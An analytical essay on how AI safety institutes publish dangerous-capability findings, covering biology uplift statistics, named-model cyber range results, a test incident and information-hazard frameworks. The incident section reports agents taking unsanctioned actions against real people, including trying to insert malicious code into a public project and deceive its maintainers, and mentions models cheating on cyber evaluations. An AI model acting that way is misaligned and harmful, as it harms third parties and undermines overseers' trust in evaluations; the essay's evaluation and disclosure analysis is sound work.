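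| Protocols written by novices | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times those of an internet-only group (interval 2.8 to 7.9) | Either group's success rate; the number of people; the time allowed |
| Plasmid design | An easy and a hard version; models reached 100% on the easy one | A figure in the text for the hard one; the basis for a claimed saving of time |
| Troubleshooting questions | Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry; the best models scored almost 90% higher | The questions and how many there were |
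| Troubleshooting from images | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three anonymised tasks; 20 runs per model | The tasks and images; how many questions and experts there were |
| Novices in the laboratory | Novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks; those who used it more did better | The tasks; the number of people; any success rate; any comparison group |

Some of the omissions are clearly right. Nobody outside government needs the virology rubric, which would amount to a checklist for a working procedure. However, it is harmless to publish the number of experts and what access they had to the web, and UK AISI had published both in May 2024. The later report covers many more models than the earlier one but gives less information about the people it compares them with.

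The report's summary refers to "PhD-level experts", but according to a caption, the baseline group for the question sets included "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Someone in that job may know a lot about regulation but very little about laboratory technique. If only one or two took part, the effect on the baseline is negligible, but the report doesn't give the number.

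The PDF of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains a few details that the web version lacks. It gives the field of each of the three image tasks, and a note on the chart says that the first model to beat the experts did so on two of them. The text of both versions says only that models outperformed experts for the first time in mid-2025, which a reader would reasonably take to mean on all three tasks.

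UK AISI was more cautious about models' ability to design plasmids, the small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, than about the consequences. It found that models could look up the pieces they needed but still struggled to design a complete plasmid. It nevertheless called AI-assisted design a "major shift" that might cut the work from weeks to days, and gave no timings to support this. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news article about the report, repeated the estimate but left out the difficulty with complete designs.

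### Turning relative scores back into marks

UK AISI reports most of its results relative to expert performance. Readers can see whether models are improving and roughly when they overtook specialists, without learning what knowledge the tests required, but they can easily misread the size of a result.

The best biology result was 60% above the expert baseline of 38%, or about 61% correct (38 × 1.6). Adding 60 percentage points instead would give 98% and wrongly suggest that models had almost no room to improve. In 2022 the models were 40% below the baseline, or about 23% correct. The improvement is large, but the best model still missed more than a third of the marks on a test that UK AISI had designed to be difficult.

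Readers can do this calculation only because UK AISI published the baselines, and they need the exact figures. In the companion blog post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI wrote that biology PhD holders average 40–50%, although its chart used the 38% figure. A reader who used the 40–50% range would estimate the best model's score at between 64% and 80%.

Relative scores are also hard to compare across subjects. A model with 61% on both question sets would be 60% ahead of the experts in biology but only 27% ahead in chemistry, because the chemistry experts scored higher, at 48%. The report describes chemistry as "quickly catching up", but some of the gap between the subjects may reflect the lower expert score in biology. The maximum possible lead also shrinks as the expert score rises. On the image task where experts scored 64%, a perfect model would be only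 56% ahead.

Some expert baselines are even lower. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a virology test on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, so a model that scored twice as high would answer only about 44% correctly.

In the executive summary, UK AISI described models as up to 90% better than experts "at providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments" (a wet lab is one where people handle chemicals or biological material). The experts scored 44%, so a score 90% higher is about 84%, which is impressive. But the models were answering written questions about common problems, and other models marked the answers. The result shows that models know a lot about failed experiments, but not that a person working in a lab would be 90% more likely to fix one with a model's help.

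### The odds ratio

In the result that attracted the most attention, people with no scientific background wrote a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a model as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval, which shows the statistical uncertainty, ran from 2.8 to 7.9. All of it is well above 1, so this is good evidence that the models helped.

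The odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't show how much the models raised the success rate, because it compares odds rather than probabilities. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.52, which is a success rate of 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or 34%. In general, if the internet group's rate is *p*, the model group's rate is 4.7*p* ÷ (1 − *p* + 4.7*p*). The table applies this formula to four invented rates for the internet group.

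| Internet group | Model group | Range from the interval | Uplift in percentage points | Times as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3–7% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24–47% | 24 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 32 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 95% | 92–97% | 15 | 1.2 |

With an odds ratio of 4.7, the uplift could be anywhere from almost nothing to 37 points, and the right policy depends on where it falls. In the first row, nearly everyone fails the task, and a model helps only slightly. In the last row, most amateurs can already write the protocol with a search engine, so restricting models would achieve little and a government should concentrate on materials and equipment. In the middle rows, the model makes a large difference, so its safeguards matter most.

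Transformer reported that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That is close to correct only if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded. If half of that group succeeded, the model group was about 1.6 times as likely to succeed. When a report gives only an odds ratio, readers can easily mistake it for a ratio of probabilities.

The article added that UK AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory. UK AISI did try selected protocols in a laboratory, but to check the scores given to AI-written protocols. It did not report having the novices carry out their own protocols there.

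Both the web version and the full PDF omit the success rates and the number of participants. The interval allows a rough estimate of the study's size. If it is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, each group must have produced at least about 130 protocols. But the report doesn't state the confidence level, one person may have written several protocols, and the estimate would be unreliable if the analysis was more complicated.

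UK AISI has allowed more detail about a similar study in computer security. It commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial of people below expert level, and RAND published the number of participants (157).

### Whether the missing rate would help an attacker

The internet group's success rate contains no instructions, but it would give an attacker a rough idea of how hard the writing task is for an amateur. A low rate would probably put people off, while a high rate could encourage someone who had assumed the task was beyond them. That makes a high rate an attention hazard, so there is a real case for caution in publishing it.

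That case is weaker than it looks, because UK AISI had already published the information more encouraging to an attacker. It had named the kind of procedure and reported that a model greatly improves an amateur's odds. The starting rate adds little to those two facts, but a health ministry could use it to work out whether it is facing the first row of the table or the last.

UK AISI could also have reduced the risk by printing both success rates but calling the task "a virology protocol" instead of naming the procedure. Policymakers would have lost almost no useful information. If the exact rates still seemed too sensitive, "fewer than one in ten" or "about half" would have been enough to show the size of the effect.

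### The laboratory studies

Writing a protocol may not be a very good proxy for carrying it out. Pencharz and colleagues warned that written tasks involve no trial and error, although working out why an experiment has failed is likely to be a major obstacle in practice. They thought it unclear whether long-form tasks could stand in for studies in which people do the work themselves. A rubric score gives a good deal of information about the plan but none about the person's manual skill.

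The Trends Report has two sentences on UK AISI's studies of people doing laboratory work. It reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The first finding does not include a comparison with novices who had no model. The second could mean that the model's advice works, or that determined people both ask more questions and do better experiments. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents these findings as AI helping non-experts to succeed at laboratory work that would "previously have been out of reach". Supporting that claim would require a comparison group of novices without AI.

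UK AISI wrote in the Trends Report that it aimed to release more of these results. By November 2026, its blog listed only two further chemistry and biology posts, both dated 26 October, and neither was a study of novices in a laboratory. One covered filtering the training data of protein models. The other, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), mentions that the chemistry and biology team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The people who decide on safeguards may well have the missing numbers, then, though hospitals and universities do not.

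Researchers outside government have published laboratory studies of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned novices to use either language models or the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers registered their design in advance. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the trial, so the board wasn't wholly independent. Still, the trial shows that a team can publish a detailed study of novices after a security review.

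The models in that trial did not improve the novices' performance. That doesn't necessarily contradict UK AISI's finding, since novices with a model may well succeed at hard tasks even if novices with a search engine succeed just as often. The tasks and the models may also have differed. To reconcile the two results, readers need to know what comparison group UK AISI used, if any, and have a general description of its tasks.

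Smaller studies can be useful if their limits are clear. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, states in its summary that it was too small to give statistically significant results. It also reports several points at which controls might limit malicious use of a model while still allowing beneficial use. If UK AISI's laboratory studies were equally small, saying so in one sentence would stop readers from giving them too much weight.

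### Too much alarm and too little

When a report leaves out the test, readers make their own assumptions about what the scores mean. A high biology score doesn't measure how easily someone could build a weapon, though an alarmed reader may take it that way. A model that answers difficult questions may still write a poor protocol, a novice may fail to carry out a good one, and even a successful experiment is a long way from a weapon. UK AISI warned that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world, but it put the warning in an appendix, far from the scores.

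The questions are secret, the success rates are missing and the laboratory evidence takes up two sentences. A sceptical reader can fairly complain about this, but would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The odds ratio is evidence of a real effect on writing protocols, even though the size of that effect is unknown, and unpublished laboratory results could be either more or less worrying than the published ones.

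A sceptic could misuse the outside trial in the same way, by citing it as proof that the need for laboratory skill protects the public from AI-assisted attacks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding them back, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but much weaker evidence about current ones.

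Some biosecurity researchers think that official and company assessments lean too far towards reassurance. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that assessments create a false sense of security when they use inadequate benchmarks and treat tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice, as a barrier. They pointed to a past case in which someone carried out difficult chemistry, and argued that models can put much of this know-how into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warned against relying on laboratory inexperience as a security strategy.

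Their argument is a good reason not to count on novices being clumsy, but a historical case can't show how much a particular model helps. Measuring that requires comparing people with and without the model and reporting both groups' success rates. UK AISI has published half of such a comparison for writing protocols and has not yet published one for laboratory work.

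## Publishing cyber results

UK AISI tells the public far more about hacking than about biology. In 2026 it named the models it had tested, described the simulated networks they attacked and gave the number of attempts. In early August it also published an account of one of its own tests that went wrong, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

### From pooled scores to named models

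UK AISI's Trends Report of December 2025 gives cyber results as averages over groups of tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need. AISI reported that the best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. It did not name the models, and wrote that it was trying to show trends, not to "compare specific models or developers". One of its cyber ranges had nine flags, which are short pieces of text hidden in the network. AISI published results for only the first three and scored each in isolation, so readers could not tell how far any model would get in a continuous attack.

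Pooled results work well for measuring progress, but a hospital can't use them to learn what any particular model can do. The Trends Report estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. UK AISI had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the next two leading models exceeded even the faster trend.

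UK AISI had named models before. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It had a stronger reason to name a model in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview and, according to Epoch AI, considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Outsiders wanted to know whether Mythos Preview was that dangerous, and they could not have learned that from an anonymous score.

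UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. UK AISI explained that the model got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

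Naming models encourages people to rank them, often on very weak evidence. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later, and gentic.news reported that it narrowly beat Mythos Preview on expert tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%. That lead is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's own two scores, 73% in April and 68.6% in the later comparison. The gentic.news article also reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at The Last Ones, while Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* later reported three successes.

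A model's public name may not identify exactly which version UK AISI tested. Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same public name. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May the newer version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

On 23 July 2026, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers.

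The institutes used two tests. The first, The Last Ones, they described as a network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. The second, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Some figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

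| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the most serious level of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole range once in ten attempts. That looks like a 10% success rate, but ten attempts are too few to measure the rate at all precisely. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the true rate *p* at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts:

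1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

The upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding once or not at all:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 45%

At the lower end of the interval, an attacker would need about 400 attempts for each success, and at the upper end about two. The test can't distinguish between these very different threats. The same calculation gives 35% to 93% for the best model in earlier tests, which succeeded seven times in ten, so the two models' intervals overlap. One success proves that the model can finish the range, and CAISI claimed no more than that when it wrote that Kimi K3 "is capable of" attacking small, weakly defended systems.

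The average step is better for comparing models because all ten attempts contribute to it. If one attempt reached step 32 and the average was 17, the other nine averaged about 15. TechInformed explained that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore done less than half the work, although The Decoder described Kimi K3 as getting "halfway".

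ExploitBench shows the clearest gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest US models. Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws, whereas the US models succeeded on 49%. If the flaws are a fair sample of similar ones, Kimi K3's true success rate is probably below about 9%. It still scored 32% overall because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress.

CAISI also placed the models on a single scale of cyber ability, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The Decoder misreported this as a tenfold increase in probability, the same mistake Transformer made with UK AISI's biology result. If a model solves half of its tasks, multiplying its odds by ten raises its success rate to 91%. CAISI warned that Kimi K3's position on the scale was less certain than other models' because it was based only on ExploitBench.

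Readers can also compare these results with UK AISI's from April, which used the same range and the same limit on how much text a model could process. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July, about the same as the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 managed in April, when it was the second-best model. Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the leading models, but only by months. Earlier in July, UK AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

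The ranking can also mislead readers about which model is more useful to a criminal. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with no special access may therefore get more use from a weaker model that helps than from a stronger one that refuses. The assessment includes both facts about safeguards, but its headline comparison covers only ability.

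### How the caveats change the finding

CAISI and UK AISI stated the limitations of the cyber range immediately after reporting Kimi K3's success. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it. The model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

Given these caveats, a bank whose staff watch its network day and night can discount the result somewhat. A dental practice with no security staff has less reason to, because the range has none either. Both can infer from the starting conditions that keeping intruders out is still worthwhile.

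The range was deliberately built with a path through it, so there was always one for the model to find. A real network may have several or none, so the success rate on the range isn't the chance of breaking into a given company. The range also doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, which matters more when the model usually fails. If an attacker succeeds once in ten tries, any of the nine failures could expose the attack on a monitored network.

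None of these caveats would help an attacker, who already knows that some companies defend their networks. TechInformed and The Decoder also reported one of them, that the range had no active defenders. By contrast, UK AISI had put its general warning about its biology scores in an appendix.

### Zero Energy

A caveat in one report can also identify a limitation for the next test to remove. In April, UK AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a range with stronger security and no deliberate attack path. The abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the purpose of the test, names the three models and states that their cyber safeguards were off.

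GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, so even this small sample supports a much firmer conclusion than Kimi K3's one success in ten. But all of these runs were on one network, and more runs on it would not show how the models would do on another.

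Some of the published details help readers judge the word "hardened". *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. Readers learn that competent people tried to make the network secure, but not how they arranged it. UK AISI also wrote that the models had carried out original security research and built their own tools, which is a level 2 description of what may be the most important finding.

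Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) listed the limits that UK AISI had disclosed. The range had automated security controls but no team responding to alarms, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. UK AISI also admitted that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, so they began almost as if they had already broken in. The next version of the range will test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

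That admission affects how far the result supports OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. UK AISI concluded that Zero Energy supported the rating, particularly on the second condition. That is a fair reading, but UK AISI also disclosed two facts that weaken it. The head start means the attack was not entirely "from start to finish", and a target with nobody defending it is only partly hardened.

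### Why institutes disclose more than in biology

Patches should make a cyber finding less dangerous over time, but only if people install them, so an evaluator can't assume that a detail is safe to publish because a patch exists. The NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September 2026, helped by cheap open models, and that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of flaws "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

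Unpatched flaws are a clearer exception. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, where a success can mean the model has found a flaw unknown to the manufacturer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* summarised those results by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category. The Trends Report pools scores in the same way, and here there is a strong reason to do so, because describing a successful attack before the manufacturer has released a fix would give criminals something they could use immediately.

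The statement that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks will stay useful to attackers for as long as the model is worth using, because Moonshot has since released its weights. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and as UK AISI pointed out in the Trends Report, developers cannot patch weaknesses in a model that other people run. If a company learns of a gap in a closed model's safeguards, it can close the gap, after which the published finding is of little use to attackers.

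It was still right to publish that statement, even though it is an attention hazard. Anyone with access to the model could discover the same thing by asking it for help, and companies needed to know before the weights came out. These reasons justify reporting that the safeguards failed to stop the model, but not printing requests that worked, and the institutes did not print any.

The best reason for openness is probably that defenders need a warning. The NCSC acted on that need by publishing its own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day that UK AISI published Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Many organisations can't patch that fast. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers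 much more than defenders* (2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

The need to warn defenders doesn't justify publishing every detail. A company would respond the same way whether Kimi K3 reached step 12 or step 22. It needs to know that cheap models can now get through weakly defended networks, what kind of network the institutes tested and what to do about it. The finer figures are mainly for researchers and policymakers, and institutes can publish them because they are harmless.

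Public benchmarks make disclosure easier because describing one reveals nothing new. However, ExploitBench was useful only briefly. In July the strongest American models averaged 76%, and by September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was reporting a score of 100%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and concluded that the original test was exhausted. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. In either case, evaluators have to keep replacing public tests or keep some tasks private. UK AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

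As long as the model stays inside the simulation, an attack on a simulated network harms no one, so an institute can describe it without exposing a victim. But in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and UK AISI also had an incident.

### A test that reached real people

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents had open internet access and the developers' cyber filters were off. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI stopped the test within about an hour and reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers,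 one of whom refused the code.

The table shows what the institute put in its public post and what it left out. A 35-page technical report gives more detail.

| Subject | Included in the post | Left out of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | GitHub, the platform where most of the activity took place | The software project, the individuals and the other affected parties |
| Models | Anthropic's Mythos 5 (17 actions) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2 actions) | The names of the other five models |
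| Methods | Four kinds of behaviour, described in general terms | The malicious code and the messages |
| Harm | No evidence of resulting real-world harm | Details of some actions that had a "limited real-world effect" |
| The institute's own part | Open internet access, no live monitoring and faulty instructions in some runs | The number of runs with faulty instructions |

UK AISI's choices about victims were sensible. It told GitHub before publishing, and the company could confirm that the agents had broken its rules and help remove what they had left behind. Naming the project would have drawn attention to volunteers who had done nothing wrong, and might have encouraged someone else to try the same target. The project's users lost little by not knowing, since the code never got into the project.

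The description of methods is more specific than a statement that agents "acted outside their instructions". Maintainers of public software can use it to learn what kinds of approach to expect. Criminals already use similar tricks on people, and the description omits the code and the messages, so an attacker can copy very little from it.

Naming the two models lets readers work out a rate for each. Agents overstepped in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and in 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%), with both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions coming from that one run. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. UK AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other settings, and it did not know how far the agents had understood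 that they were acting in the real world.

UK AISI was investigating its own mistakes, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it played anything down. It did disclose several unflattering facts, including that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, had been too slow to revisit that decision, and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. By late October its blog had added posts on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. A third post reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations allowed the institute to study the behaviour without involving real people.

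### What outsiders made of the detail

Readers of the Mythos Preview report relied heavily on its caveats. Tom Quinn, a journalist at the technology site Digit, wrote that the "jury is still out" because UK AISI could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The law firm Stephenson Harwood thought the evaluation supported a position between hype and dismissal, and valued it for confirming some of what Anthropic had claimed. Both conclusions follow from the report, and readers could not have reached either from a pooled score for unnamed models.

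Naming models also let sceptics compare them. According to Epoch AI, some argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the most alarming claims about Mythos Preview, but the lack of visible disasters is weak evidence of what either model could do with its safeguards off.

Thesis9 called UK AISI "unusually direct" about the limits of Zero Energy. It also corrected a claim in some of the coverage that the model had done in five hours what had taken humans five months. Five months was how long UK AISI spent building the network, not how long a human attacker would need to break into it. The model's fastest run took five hours. Constantin's article put that run in its headline but gave the median of 15.4 hours further down.

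The incident report produced the sharpest disagreement. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' models. The details in the post make that hard to believe, since GitHub confirmed that its rules had been broken and the events reflect badly on the institute itself. Country News took the report as evidence that safeguards around agent testing were lax. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", although the report's title used the phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour". He placed responsibility on the people who ran the test, and he could do so using facts UK AISI had published about itself.

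## Judging whether a passage could help an attacker

Most of the choices described so far, such as whether to name a design tool or print an amateur success rate, depend on someone guessing what an attacker could do with a draft sentence. Two papers help make that guess less arbitrary. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests how to weigh that harm in biology. Neither is about AI reports, but together they supply most of the questions an editor needs to ask.

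### How true information causes harm

Bostrom, a philosopher, distinguished hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specific content, such as the blueprint for a weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the blueprint, and sometimes just from a demonstration that the thing is possible. An *attention hazard* can arise even when the idea and the data are both public, because attackers have many options and a warning about the most potent ones shortens their search. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

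Data hazards mostly occur at level 5 of the five levels of detail, but an idea hazard can arise at level 2 and an attention hazard at level 1. Cutting detail therefore removes the data hazard first and may never remove the attention hazard.

Two more of Bostrom's hazards depend on who is writing and how. In a *signaling hazard*, communicating reveals something about the sender, so a government's choice of warnings might show what it fears. In an *evocation hazard*, a vivid description affects people in a way that dry prose would not.

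Bostrom chose not to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so an editor who used only his catalogue could find a hazard in almost any sentence.

### Six questions for a draft sentence

Lewis and colleagues were more practical, and most of the questions below come from their paper. A harmless example is a town council's draft report on bicycle theft that includes the sentence "Thieves can open the lock on the station's north shed with a hairpin."

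| Question | Answer for the bicycle shed |
|---|---|
| What does the sentence add to public sources? | A video already shows that this make of lock opens with a hairpin. The sentence adds the place. |
| Which attacker could use it? | A passing teenager. A professional with bolt cutters doesn't need it. |
| Which obstacle does it remove? | The lock, which is the only obstacle there is. |
| Does it draw attention to an overlooked option? | Yes. Few people would think of trying a hairpin. |
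| Who needs it for defence? | The station manager, who can replace the lock. |
| Would a less specific wording serve the same reader? | Yes. The council can phone the manager and print "Some station sheds need better locks." |

An editor can usually answer the first question with a web search. Lewis and colleagues consider information high-risk only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available. But a search is not enough, because a public fact can still create an attention hazard.

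Whether to share an easy discovery can depend on how many likely attackers there are and how skilled they are. If they are few and highly skilled, sharing it does little harm, since they probably know it already or would soon work it out. If they are numerous and unskilled, many of them may be unable to work it out alone, so sharing it could help them.

For the third question, Lewis and colleagues compared a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is more dangerous when attackers already have most of the others, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. Information that can make up for something attackers lack, such as money or an experienced colleague, also deserves extra care.

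The question about defence exists because secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they kept its genetic sequence out of the public database. The journal agreed because no treatment existed, but withholding the sequence limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins and showed that the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed, which the secrecy had made harder to discover.

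The last question is often the best place to start, because an editor can answer it without knowing anything about attackers. If a vaguer sentence tells the intended reader just as much, the editor doesn't need to estimate how dangerous the specific one is. The other five questions matter when the detail is useful to that reader.

When the answers are uncertain, Lewis and colleagues recommended caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. That rule alone could justify cutting almost anything, but they added that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. This is a good argument for publishing figures such as the success rates missing from UK AISI's study of novices.

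RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) turns similar questions into a formal procedure. Project leaders answer 26 questions across two forms, and repeat them when the project ends. They score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and the combined result points to an action. In the worked example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 lead to publishing the results without the method or the sensitive data, which is roughly level 3. The framework warns that a scoring grid can put a probability of 0.01% in the same box as one of 1%, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. The procedure suits a whole research project better than a single sentence, but an editor can also choose to publish a result without its method.

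### Did public warnings prompt al-Qaeda?

Lewis and colleagues stated as fact that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological weapons programme. The key document is a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about such weapons, and wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make. According to *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the programme started in May 1999.

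The message is better evidence than most claims about terrorists' motives. Al-Zawahiri helped to start the programme, was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to make the story up. But it is a single remark, and he does not say which warnings he meant. The Combating Terrorism Center suggested that he may have been thinking of the American defence secretary William Cohen, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to represent a biological agent. This connection is a guess, but if it is right, the broadcast is a striking example of an evocation hazard.

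There is also evidence of older motives. A former CIA director dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda had had a committee on such weapons since the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, the year before the message. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on these weapons to longstanding ambition.

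These accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction and the warnings led it to consider biological ones. The message is fairly strong evidence that warnings influenced the choice of weapon, but weak evidence that they made al-Qaeda want weapons of mass destruction. Nobody can know whether al-Zawahiri would have come across the idea anyway.

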